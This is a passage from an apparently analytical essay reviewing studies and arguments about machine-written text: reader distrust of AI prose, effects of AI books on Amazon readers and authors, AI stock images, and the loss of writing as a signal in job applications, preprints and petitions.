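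In a June 2026 Gartner survey cited by Wu and colleagues, 49% of American consumers said that generative AI had made content quality worse. This is compatible with the LinkedIn results, because each author can gain attention by writing longer posts and posting more often while the feed as a whole becomes more tedious. Wu and colleagues think this may be happening. LinkedIn recently gave users a way to report slop.

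But the survey doesn't measure quality either. Like Breck, people can blame AI only for text they recognise as AI-written. None of the posts in the study carried a label. Wu and colleagues cite another experiment, in which labels disclosing AI content reduced engagement on TikTok.

### "ai;dr"

Some readers refuse AI-written text on principle. Their shorthand is "ai;dr", for "AI; didn't read", after the older "tl;dr", for "too long; didn't read". Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, traces it to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. It spread in February 2026, when a developer applied it to a long resignation letter from an Anthropic safety researcher. Two days later, a blog post titled "ai;dr" reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News. The blogger asked why anyone should read what someone else couldn't be bothered to write.

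Furze distinguishes "tl;dr", which means that a text takes too long to read, from "ai;dr", which means that its author has not earned the reader's time, however short the text is. This is quite persuasive as a matter of fairness between two people, since a colleague who spends ten seconds generating a report has little right to complain if nobody reads it.

The argument against reading text that nobody took the trouble to write is less convincing as advice to readers about their own interests. Some investors apparently found AP's automated earnings reports useful, though no person wrote them. A deaf viewer who refuses an automatic lecture summary because nobody took the trouble to write it mainly harms themselves.

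Readers who apply the rule also can't see how much work an author did, which may include supplying the notes, rejecting most of a model's suggestions and rewriting the rest. Furze compares this problem to an experiment by Elizabeth Newton, in which people tapped out the rhythm of well-known songs. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to recognise half the songs, but listeners recognised 3 out of 120.

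### Whether clear prose still means clear thought

*Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (Mills, 2026) gives a more practical reason to stop reading. Mills, an editor, argues that writing used to be evidence of thinking, because anyone who tried to explain something they didn't understand produced a mess until they sorted out the idea. But a model can turn a vague idea into clear sentences. If the author asks for sources, it may find poor ones and cite them with authority, and if asked for objections, it may invent some that the author then answers with unnecessary caveats. The result looks careful, but the author may not have thought the idea through.

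Mills concedes that a half-generated text could contain a good idea from someone who lacked the time or skill to write it up, but says "it ain't worth checking". Mills can be right even if such texts are better than nothing. Suppose it takes a minute to check a post for a good idea, and finding one is worth ten minutes to the reader. If one in five AI-sounding posts contains a good idea, the reader gains an average of one minute per post checked. If two in five human-sounding posts do, the gain is three minutes per post. A reader without time to check every post should skip the AI-sounding ones, even though each would be worth checking if there were nothing else to read.

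The conclusion changes if the AI-sounding post is the only one on the subject. An analyst looking for Wheeler's account of an obscure method has no better post to read. Mills's advice is therefore more convincing for essays on a crowded forum than for documentation or summaries of neglected recordings.

In a reply to Mills, Stafiniak argues that good prose was never a reliable sign of good thinking. Some elegant papers in academic philosophy are built on muddled ideas, and some original ideas appear in papers that are nearly unreadable. Someone who knows a subject deeply may even find it harder to explain because the ideas are so entangled, and a model can help put them in order. Stafiniak wants readers to judge ideas by whether they fit the facts and are internally consistent.

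That advice is reasonable for a referee who has agreed to read the whole paper, but it doesn't help someone deciding which of fifty posts to open, because judging an idea on its merits takes the time they are trying to save. Stafiniak also admits that models tend to bend a thesis towards what the author would like, so a reader who does examine the merits may need to check well beyond the text itself.

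Mills claims that attentive readers will notice AI writing. Readers can't easily test this from experience, because they never find out when they have mistaken AI prose for human writing. The blind tests suggest that this seriously biases most people's sense of how well they can spot AI writing, though less so for frequent chatbot users.

### Whether anybody vouches for the text

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong writer TsviBT, argues that the words are only part of what a reader wants. A person who asserts something stakes some of their reputation on it, and others can ask what they meant, trace where they got it, and remember later whether they were right. If two people make the same accusation, for instance, it matters whether both heard it from the same third person. A model's text offers none of this because no one vouches for it.

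TsviBT also argues against publishing such text. If it says something surprising that the person posting it hasn't investigated, they don't know enough to post it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If the text says nothing surprising, there is no reason to post it.

The first step is sound and applies to much of what people now post, but the last two are doubtful. Fourie's researcher has investigated her subject thoroughly but writes English slowly, so a model may well help her produce a better page. An unsurprising text can also be useful to people who would never have looked up the facts, as the village bus guide shows.

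People can also vouch for words they did not compose. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note takes responsibility for it, as does a Utah police officer who certifies an AI-drafted report. Readers need someone who has checked the text, will answer questions about it and will accept the blame if it is wrong. TsviBT partly accepts this, writing that the objection weakens the more a person changes the model's text. But a signature gives readers little assurance if the signer has only skimmed the draft.

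Readers have to trust the author more for some texts than for others. They can test installation instructions by following them, but they have to take a writer's word for what the writer saw or believes. Similarly, Willison (2026) writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses "I" himself, but lets a model update software documentation. He then removes reasons the model has made up, such as a claim that a design makes the code easier to maintain.

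Readers use an author's phrasing to work out which claims the author is sure of and which are only ideas to try out. Stafiniak concedes that this evidence becomes unreliable when a model chooses the phrasing, and that labelling the text as co-written doesn't fix the problem. Stafiniak suggests that authors say explicitly which claims they would defend. The problem matters less for minutes or a bus guide, because readers aren't using those to learn what the author thinks.

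### Whether readers tire of the style

One explanation for the difference between blind tests and complaints is that readers tire of AI's mannerisms. A dramatic short sentence or a list of three may be good the first time but is irritating by the fiftieth, even if the fiftieth text is no worse than the first. Mills's complaint that AI prose is "all just so same-y" fits this explanation, as does the frequent users' skill at recognising words AI uses unusually often.

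The results of Chakrabarty and colleagues are consistent with the idea that readers tire of AI writing's recognisable habits. Trained writers, who probably notice clichés more, disliked the AI passages until fine-tuning removed most of these habits. But these readers may have had higher standards, and fine-tuning could have improved the writing in other ways. A blind choice between two short passages also can't measure fatigue, which builds up over many texts.

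*Can Humans Tell?* found that people became less accurate after about 30 items and increasingly called texts fake. This is weak evidence of fatigue with AI style, because participants could just have been tired of the task. The average participant also judged only two or three items, so few people can have reached 30.

A proper test of whether repetition makes readers like a model's style less would give people fifty useful texts over several weeks. One group would get texts in a single model's usual style, and another would get the same information in many styles. If both groups liked the first text equally but the single-style group liked the last text less than the other group did, repetition would be the likely cause. Researchers could also check whether the extra engagement for AI-assisted LinkedIn posts shrinks as such posts become more common.

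Readers may instead have learned to treat the mannerisms as a warning of careless work. If so, a trusted person's assurance that they checked the text should help, but only different prose will help if readers are tired of the style.

Fatigue would also harm other writers, since each new text in the familiar style would make readers more tired of the next one, whoever wrote it. Furze notes that "delve" was an ordinary word before 2023, and that the Nigerian business English of people who helped train early models may have influenced the models' vocabulary. A Nigerian writer who has always used the word can now lose readers because of it.

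## Whether machine-written text crowds out better human writing

Machine-written text may crowd out better human writing even though readers can ignore the texts they dislike. Good writing may get less attention if it becomes harder to find among a larger amount of poor writing. Authors may each earn less if readers spend about the same money on many more texts. Writers may also lose motivation and write less, take less care or give up.

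Machine-written text can waste readers' time, reduce authors' income or discourage authors from writing, and each of these can happen without the others. Readers may look through more bad books before buying the same good ones, which takes more of their time but doesn't reduce authors' income. A novelist whose sales haven't fallen may still stop writing because a machine can now produce something similar in an afternoon.

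The market for e-books offers some of the best evidence on all three. Amazon lets authors publish without a publisher's approval, and it shows each book's sales rank and number of ratings.

### Why the hundredth-best book matters

Nobody can reliably predict which new books readers will like. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, therefore treat the quality of each book as a random draw from a bell curve, where "quality" means whatever makes people buy it. If AI makes books easier to write, there are more draws, but their average may be lower. Readers mostly choose among the better books, so the quality of the tenth-best or hundredth-best new book matters more to them than the average.

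When authors release more books, the hundredth-best can be better even if the typical book is worse. Suppose authors release 1,000 books a month, with an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The hundredth-best is better than 90% of them and scores about 1.28. If authors instead release 5,000 books a month, with the same standard deviation but an average of −0.5, the hundredth-best is better than 98% of them and scores about 1.55.

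This depends on the spread. If the 5,000 books are all rather alike, with a spread of 0.5, the hundredth-best scores only about 0.53.

| Rank | 1,000 books, average 0, spread 1 | 5,000 books, average −0.5, spread 1 | 5,000 books, average −0.5, spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2.33 | 2.38 | 0.94 |
| 100th | 1.28 | 1.55 | 0.53 |
| 500th | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

With the wider spread, the extra books barely improve the quality of the book ranked tenth, because the lower average nearly cancels the benefit of having more books, but they greatly improve the one ranked five-hundredth. The narrower spread makes the best books much worse. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors about the study, the economist Andrey Fradkin suggests that AI may make it easier to write a good-enough book but produce fewer outstanding ones, because it makes books more similar.

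In the last column of the table, the similar books replace the original ones. If AI instead adds books to the original 1,000, the hundredth-best book can't get worse, however bad the additions are. Bad books can then harm readers only by making good ones harder to find or by discouraging human authors.

Good books can be hard to find. In the example, 100 of the original 1,000 books score at least 1.28. After the increase to 5,000 with the wider spread, about 187 do, but their share falls from 10% to less than 4%. A reader who opens books at random and previews each for two minutes would take an average of 20 minutes to find one that good before the increase and about 53 minutes after it. A reader with an accurate ranking would still find one immediately and would have more to choose from.

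The model's optimistic conclusion therefore depends on readers being able to find the good books and ignore the rest with little effort. Economists call this "free disposal". Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that star ratings may help. The economics blog Conversable Economist similarly describes the wider choice as a modest gain to society if people can easily ignore the low-quality output.

### What happened to books on Amazon

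Amazon's figures show about ten million English-language e-books released from 2020 to 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel found that monthly releases rose from roughly 100,000 in mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Travel books increased most, and about nine times as many came out in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022.

The researchers measured quality by counting how many people had rated each of 331,360 randomly sampled books, adjusting for how long each book had been on sale. They also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of these books through an AI detector, which flagged AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023 but in 53% of those from 2025.

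Average quality fell. AI books had 61% fewer ratings than human-written books released in the same category and month, and their star ratings were lower too. But there were more moderately good books. In categories where releases grew faster, books outside each month's top 200 had more ratings than books at the same rank had before, while the top 200 showed no clear change. This pattern resembles the example with the wider spread, where the extra books help most further down the list.

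Many of the extra books had hardly any readers. In the January 2026 version of the study, Reimers and Waldfogel mention one author whose 456 titles in their data had 37 ratings in total. Such books are unlikely to take many sales from anyone, although they may still clutter search results.

Most of the quality gap reflects who uses AI. Reimers and Waldfogel followed individual authors in eight smaller categories, where AI books from 2025 had 78% fewer ratings than other books. When they compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to 29%. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful were more likely to use AI.

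This fits the "better than nothing" argument fairly well, since some of the newcomers would probably never have finished a book without AI. The remaining 29% is less encouraging for established authors, whose AI-assisted books attract fewer readers than their other work. But some of them may have used AI mainly for books they cared less about, so the figure doesn't isolate AI's effect.

### How much readers gained

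To estimate what the additional books were worth to readers, Reimers and Waldfogel used a standard economic model of choice. In its simplest form, the value of a set of books is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ*e*^*δ*)

where *δ* is the quality of a book and Σ adds up *e*^*δ* for every book in the set. A popular book adds a lot to the total, and an unread one adds almost nothing. The full version also allows for similarity between books, because somebody who reads an AI-written mystery might otherwise have read a human-written one.

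By this measure, AI books raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Under other assumptions about how easily one book replaces another, the 2025 gain ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%. The gain was small relative to the number of AI books, which made up more than half of the new books in 2025.

The calculation could not have produced a loss, so only the size of the gain it estimates is informative. It compares all the books with just the human-written ones, and in this model an extra book never reduces the total. It also leaves out the time readers spend searching and assumes that human authors would have written the same books without AI.

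The formula also shows how much lost human writing would cancel the gain. The 7.2% figure implies that AI books received about 12% of the ratings that the researchers expect 2025's books to collect. Readers would have gained nothing if competition from AI had led human authors to abandon books that would have attracted about as many readers as the AI books did.

The estimate has shrunk since the study first appeared. In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel projected that AI could raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half in the long run. They compared a market where every available book was produced under the conditions of 2023–2025 with one where every book was produced under those of 2020–2022. With the same number of books, consumer surplus would have been 13% lower under the later conditions, because the average book was worse. With twice as many books it would have been 24%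 higher, and with three times as many, 53% higher.

*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the study's publisher, NBER, puts the gain from three times as many books at only about 10%. Reimers and Waldfogel have since changed "Quality" to "Usage" in the study's title, and their latest abstract calls the gain modest without giving a figure. A gain of several per cent is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence, but a gain of 25–50% is not. "Usage" is also more accurate, because the number of ratings measures a book's popularity and is a poor guide to its literary merit or accuracy.

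### Sales spread over more books

Authors may not have shared in readers' gains. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined authors' sales using 14,419 romances, mysteries, fantasies and other popular fiction e-books, nearly all self-published, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book through an AI detector and matched the book to daily sales records from a large publisher. They excluded books that hardly sold. Readers were not told whether any of the books contained AI text.

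The table covers sales before publication and in the first 90 days after it.

| Share of the text detected as AI | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with substantial AI text (more than 25%) made up a smaller share of sales than of titles. They were also rarer among the most successful books, making up 10% of the books in the top 5% by early sales. But their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the spring of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

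By early 2026, 19.2 times as many books were selling at least one copy per quarter as in early 2023, but their total revenue was only 8.9 times as high, so average revenue per selling book fell by about half. This drop exaggerates the problem because the data include only books released since January 2023. Every book in the data was new at the start, but by the end many had been on sale for years, and most books sell best soon after they come out.

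Comparing launch periods avoids this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the early revenue of books released in 2023 and 2025, counting only books that sold at least one copy. Revenue per book fell in six of the eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so AI books that sold badly don't account for the whole decline. However, revenue per book rose in 2024, both for books with AI text and for those without, before falling below its 2023 level.

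### Why the fall in revenue does not prove that AI caused it

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as "associational". They had no similar market without AI books, so they could not estimate what authors would otherwise have earned. Earnings may also have changed because readers had less money to spend, lost interest in some kinds of fiction or moved to other entertainment, or because human authors competed more with one another.

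The researchers' best evidence against a general decline comes from fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, which AI reached latest and least. Revenue per book with no AI text rose by 35% there. This is what one would expect if AI books caused the losses in the other genres, but it is only one genre, and a genre can become fashionable for reasons unrelated to AI.

They also found that books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 sales places when a genre had the fewest AI books, and about 63% when it had the most. Part of that difference is to be expected, because if AI books make up more of a genre, they will take more of its top places even if readers are no more inclined than before to choose any particular AI book.

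A change in the mix of authors who avoid AI is a less convincing explanation for the lost revenue. Reimers and Waldfogel found that weaker authors were more likely to adopt AI, so the average revenue of those who didn't should have risen.

Crowding out is therefore plausible, but the book data don't show how much of the loss came from AI. A stronger test would need a comparison group of otherwise similar books that AI could not compete with.

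### How readers can gain while authors lose

Suppose that 100 novels share sales of $100,000, or $1,000 each. Other authors then use AI to write 50 more, which bring in $15,000, and total sales rise to $110,000. The original novels now share $95,000, or $950 each. Readers who switched to the new books presumably liked them better or preferred their lower price, and some people bought books they would not otherwise have bought. Readers and the new authors gain, while the original authors lose.

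The findings of the two book studies are compatible because Reimers and Waldfogel estimate the value to readers, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measure authors' revenue. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers may benefit from greater variety and lower prices, but consider the overall effect unclear. In the sample Reimers and Waldfogel tested, AI books cost an average of about $8, compared with nearly $17 for the others.

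Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of ratings per human-written book stayed roughly constant, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per human-written book fell. The results may differ because the first study included non-fiction and books from traditional publishers, while the second covered self-published popular fiction, where AI books may be closer substitutes. Authors can also earn less from the same number of readers if prices fall.

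American courts are deciding whether AI developers may train models on books without permission, and they consider the effect on the market for the originals. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge suggested that flooding a market with machine-written substitutes could count against a developer, but noted that the authors who sued had not supplied evidence of this. Under that theory, a benefit to readers would not cancel the harm to authors.

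### An image market with a comparison group

In December 2022, one of the largest websites selling stock photographs and illustrations began to accept AI-generated images, provided that sellers labelled them. It still banned AI images of real brands because of copyright concerns. AI images could therefore start to appear in searches for "tennis ball", but mostly not in searches for "Starbucks".

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) used the branded searches as a comparison group, which the book studies lack. They followed 1,841 search terms, covering almost 3.3 million images, and compared the change in ordinary searches with the change in branded ones. This removes any trend that affected both equally, such as a general fall in demand for stock images.

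| Monthly outcome | Estimated effect of allowing AI images |
|---|---|
| Active sellers | Up 88% |
| Sellers of images made without AI | Down about 23% |
| New images | Up 78% |
| New images made without AI | Down by about 800 |
| Images sold | Up 39% |

Sales of images made without AI fell substantially, so buyers were replacing some of them with AI images. Images overall became more varied, and the researchers' measure of quality rose by about 2%. Images made without AI also improved on average, which suggests that the sellers who left were the weaker ones. But the number of new images rose faster than sales, so each image was less likely to sell.

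This is much better evidence of cause than the book data. It also shows that labels don't necessarily prevent crowding out, since buyers could see which images were machine-made and bought them anyway. The smallest markets, for unusual subjects, gained the most new images. Filling such neglected niches was the best readers could hope for from AI in the books example, but Goldberg and Lam found that AI took over image production in some of them almost completely.

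Goldberg and Lam also modeled how crowding out through attention could harm buyers, who have to search for an image they like. If AI images are cheap to make but bad enough, searching becomes so unrewarding that buyers leave and the market shrinks. On this website, total sales rose instead. But its staff and software screened images for quality and repetition, and a market without such checks might do worse.

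The estimates may overstate the decline in human-made images, because photographers who faced new competition in ordinary images could have started to photograph branded products instead. This would have increased the number of human-made images in the comparison group. In their January version, Reimers and Waldfogel add that some of the decline may come from artists who switched to AI, in which case the website would have lost human-made images but kept the artists.

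### Whether people write less

Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who first published between 2010 and 2022 published more from 2024 onward than before, after allowing for the usual changes over a career. According to the paper's latest abstract, the number of books these authors released without AI stayed stable. The study's figures imply that about 1.45 million new human-written e-books appeared on Amazon in 2025, compared with 1.29 million in 2022.

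This is good evidence that human authors had not quit in large numbers by the end of 2025, but it may be too early to see the full effect. A novel can take years to write, so some of the books released in 2025 were under way before AI books became common. An author who expects to earn less may also finish the current book and not start another. Book counts also don't measure how much care went into each book.

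AI also helps some authors publish more. Chakrabarty and colleagues found 385 author names with more books containing substantial AI text after the first such book, and 287 of them increased their monthly output. Established authors who do this may add competition for those who don't, so crowding out could occur even when the extra books come from existing authors.

The evidence from visual art is less reassuring. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied a major website for anime- and manga-style artwork after the launch of a prominent image generator. They focused on the majority of existing artists, who did not adopt AI as a main tool. Illustrators in this group posted significantly less than they otherwise would have, and viewers bookmarked fewer illustrations. Comic artists were less affected. A comic needs a consistent style from one picture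 to the next, which made AI a poorer substitute for their work.

Writers and artists can also lose motivation without losing income. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a study of stock image creators who reduced their output when they learned that their work was being used to train AI. They also cite an experiment in which established creators who faced competition from AI sacrificed quality. A count of new books would not show such effects, which could harm readers even if the number of human authors stayed the same.

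### What this implies for summaries, minutes and letters

Chakrabarty and colleagues expect similar dilution wherever cheap works compete for limited attention. They say popular fiction was vulnerable because it is easy to publish, readers return for familiar kinds of story, and books with and without AI text compete in the same rankings without disclosure. The writing discussed so far shares only some of these features.

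Summaries of different lectures compete with one another very little, because a summary of one lecture can't replace a summary of another in the way that one mystery novel can replace any of several hundred others. Summaries of the same lecture compete directly and mostly repeat one another. Crowding out is therefore most likely for popular subjects that people have already written about well, and least likely for the neglected recordings where the case for machine summaries is strongest.

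Readers may find it harder to choose between public summaries than between novels. Novel readers have star ratings, familiar authors and previews. A summary of an obscure lecture may have ten readers and no ratings, and those readers can't judge its accuracy without watching the lecture. The benefit depends on readers being able to find the good texts, and that assumption is weaker for summaries.

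Popularity is also a worse measure of value for factual writing than for fiction such as romance, which people read mostly for enjoyment. Readers who enjoy a travel guide may rate it before they discover that its ferry times are wrong. Travel was the fastest-growing category on Amazon and had the largest share of AI books, so the estimated gain to readers includes books whose errors could cause inconvenience. Reimers and Waldfogel did not measure accuracy.

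Income matters less for most summaries and hardly at all for minutes, since few people earn a living from writing either. A website that sells careful lecture notes could lose customers to free machine-written ones, much as photographers lost sales to AI images. More often, people would lose the motivation to write. A student who used to post notes for classmates may stop when an automatic summary appears beside every recording, even if the student's notes were better. The OpenStreetMap study similarly found that volunteers contributed less where the map already looked complete.

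Private letters barely compete with each other. A landlord who reads a tenant's complaint is not passing over a better letter to do so. If thousands of people send complaints to the same office, the letters do compete for staff time, but that is a problem of too many letters, whoever wrote them. Meeting minutes also face little competition, because a meeting needs only one set. Machine-written minutes crowd out better ones only if somebody would otherwise have taken good notes and now leaves the job to the software.

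## What happens when good prose no longer shows effort or ability

Readers have long used good writing to judge things they can't see, such as whether a job applicant is capable or a researcher is careful. When a model can write well for anyone, readers lose some of this evidence, even if every fact in the text is correct. This harms people other than the AI user, including careful writers who never used AI and readers who need another way to choose between strangers.

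### Why a careful letter was informative

In economics, a signal is a visible feature from which people infer a hidden one. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal is informative when it is harder for weak candidates to produce than for strong ones. Suppose a place on a shortlist is worth three hours of work to any programmer who applies. An able programmer needs one hour to write a letter that deals with the details of the job, while a poor one needs five because they don't understand the task well enough to discuss it. Only the able programmer writes the letter, so the employer can shortlist whoever sends one. If an AI model reduces the work to five minutes for both, both send one and the letter no longer helps the employer tell them apart.

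If a cover letter took every applicant two hours to write, all of them would still send one, and the employer would learn nothing from the effort. AI's effect on how informative letters are depends on whether it helps weak candidates more than strong ones.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, uses a mathematical model to show that AI can create more work for strong job applicants. In the model, AI saves weaker applicants more effort than it saves strong ones. Employers can then no longer identify a strong applicant by a slightly better letter, because a weak applicant with AI can match it with less effort than a strong one needs without AI. Strong applicants have to produce something much more impressive to stand out, and the additional work can outweigh what AI saves them, even when employers still end up choosing the right people. If standing out takes more effort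 than it is worth, strong applicants stop trying and everyone sends similar letters.

### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. His example was used cars, some of which are "lemons", or cars with hidden faults. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are lemons worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $7,000, the average. Owners who value their good cars at $8,000 won't sell for that. Once they leave the market, only lemons remain, and the price falls to $4,000.

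Sag sees the beginnings of the same problem in writing, where readers give attention instead of money. Readers who can't distinguish a thoughtful message from an imitation will discount both, which makes real effort less rewarding and may eventually discourage it. Sag helps run two academic roundtables on law and last year read 60 to 80 submissions for them. Only one seemed to be pure slop, but many others showed what Sag took to be signs of AI drafting. Authors who hadn't read the literature used to be easier to spot.

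Sag's essay also discusses a defence of AI-assisted scholarship by John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University. McGinnis argues that legal scholarship exists to improve public understanding of the law, so unaided labour is only a means to that end. In his view, scholars can gain from tools that extend what they can investigate, as astronomers did from the telescope. He argues that scholars who use such tools must verify their important claims, acknowledge their intellectual debts, and understand and stand behind the judgements they publish.

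McGinnis is probably right about what makes an article good, since a correct and original argument is just as useful however long it took to write. But readers can't see whether the author met McGinnis's conditions, and, as Mills argued, clear prose is no longer good evidence of careful thought.

Writing may avoid a complete collapse because, unlike most buyers and sellers of used cars, colleagues deal with each other repeatedly and remember whose reports were reliable. Being careful therefore still benefits writers among people who know them. The danger is greatest between strangers, as with job applications, unsolicited emails and papers by unknown authors.

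Readers won't start to discount good prose until they notice that it no longer shows effort or ability. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of how people judge others by their messages, suggests that many haven't noticed. It found that people still form overly positive impressions of senders, although AI use is widespread. While that lasts, both careful and careless writers get credit for good prose.

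### Job applications

The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where people post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score letters on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description.

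Before ChatGPT, a letter that was one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Applicants who wrote better letters had spent longer on them and were more likely to complete the job successfully. The average applicant took about a minute and a half to read the post and reply, so even a small effort was informative. After ChatGPT, employers gave tailored letters much less weight, and the letters no longer predicted who would complete the job successfully. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time.

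Galdin and Silbert then used the data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which employers can learn nothing from letters. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell 5%. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

These changes are simulated, and they depend on features of this market. Everything else employers could see about an applicant, including ratings and past jobs, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able workers also tended to charge more, so they did badly once employers had little but price to compare. Employers would lose less in a market where they can call an applicant's former manager.

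In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined what happened when the website introduced its AI tool in April 2023. The tool wrote a tailored letter in one click, but only for members on the more expensive plans. Employers could not see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million applications in web programming and internet marketing over eight months.

After the launch, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It fell for letters written without the tool as well as for those written with it. The lemons argument predicts this, because an employer who can't tell the two apart has to discount both. The fall was larger among employers who had recently hired someone for similar work.

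Most people sent the AI letter with little or no editing, but taking more time was still associated with more job offers. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer than usual on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted applications. Some of this may reflect people taking more trouble over jobs that suited them.

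Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the first five months. This is mild evidence against a sharp fall in the quality of the people hired, though weaker workers could have won more of the jobs without changing these overall figures much.

### Scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for similar changes in research. They collected 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on three websites where researchers share work before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). They used software to estimate from each paper's abstract whether a language model had helped write it. They then measured how authors' output changed after their first flagged paper, and compared this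 with the output of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The increase was largest for authors who probably faced a language barrier, which the researchers inferred from names and institutions. It ranged from 23.7% on arXiv, for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89.3% on bioRxiv, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions.

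Kusumegi and colleagues also measured writing complexity by the length of sentences and words. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Complex prose, previously a weak sign of careful work, had become a weak warning sign in AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

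The study can't show that AI caused either change. Authors may start to use AI during a productive period, and the software misses people who edit the model's text heavily. Reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like AI, so a lower score may not always mean weaker research. The models involved are now more than two years old.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer use prose as a guide may rely more on an author's reputation or university. That would undo some of the benefit AI had brought to researchers outside the famous English-speaking institutions. They suggest that editors could use AI to check claims and methods, but add that nobody knows how well this would work.

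### Petitions with better prose and no more support

Online petitions can be used to test whether better writing persuades people once everyone can produce it. In 2023 Change.org, the largest petition website, introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. People in the United States, Britain and Canada had access by October, eleven weeks before Australians. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.5 million petitions and uses this delay to compare trends in countries with and without the tool.

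The researchers estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions posted by people who had access to it. The median petition grew from 110 words to 164, and its reading level rose by about one and a half school grades. Petitions also became 23% more similar to one another. Independent raters judged the newer petitions better written and more persuasive.

None of this brought more support. The share of petitions with at least one comment in the first 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the share with at least ten signatures did not improve. Well-written petitions had done better than badly written ones before the tool arrived, but afterwards writing quality predicted success only weakly, or predicted failure.

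Corpus and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The tool may have improved the wording without improving the substance, and petition titles did become less specific. Readers may have suspected AI and withheld support. Or people may have felt less attached to petitions they had barely written and done less to share them. Another possibility is that petitions compete for supporters' limited time, so a better text can help one petition at another's expense but can't help all of them at once. The data don't show which explanation is right.

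The study also bears on premise 1, that the alternative is no writing. The number of people who wrote petitions did not clearly change when the tool arrived, so the tool seems mostly to have reworded petitions that people would have written anyway. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people who open the page already intend to write a petition. The website pays nothing for petitions, so people have little reason to mass-produce them.

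### How worthwhile letters slow every reply

Even letters that deserve an answer can harm other people if they arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. Suppose the tenant's complaint goes to a housing office that can handle an average of 20 letters a working day. If letters arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard formula gives the average time until the office has dealt with a letter, in days:

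1 / (20 − letters received per day)

| Letters received per day | Average time until the office has dealt with one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 days |
| 16 | 0.25 days |
| 18 | 0.5 days |
| 19 | 1 day |
| 19.5 | 2 days |
| 20 or more | No limit; the backlog keeps growing |

When the number of letters rises from 18 to 19 a day, the additional tenant waits one day, which is well worth it to get a leak repaired. But each of the other 18 tenants now waits half a day longer, which adds up to nine days. In an office that receives only ten letters a day, the same letter would delay the others by about a tenth of a day in total. Premise 4, that the effects on everyone else are small, therefore depends on how busy the recipient already is.

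The loss of signals makes congestion worse. Staff who can't tell from the writing which letters describe a real emergency have to read all of them more closely. If each letter then takes 11% longer, the office can handle only 18 a day instead of 20. If it already receives 18 a day, it will fall behind even though the number of letters hasn't increased.

Officials who run public consultations can group a campaign's identical form letters and read one of them. If a campaign uses a model to word the same objection in a thousand ways, officials have to read far more letters before they discover the repetition, and they may overestimate how many people thought about the question for themselves.

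AI can also help recipients work faster. Sag now uses it to sort his personal email, which includes many articulate, individual requests for "just 20 minutes of your time", so people are using AI both to write messages and to process them. McGinnis proposes that editors use AI to check sources and quotations and leave judgements of merit to people. Sag replies that this does not solve the volume problem, because academic institutions designed their procedures for a certain number of submissions, and even an increase in good submissions could overwhelm those procedures.

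### Two papers a month

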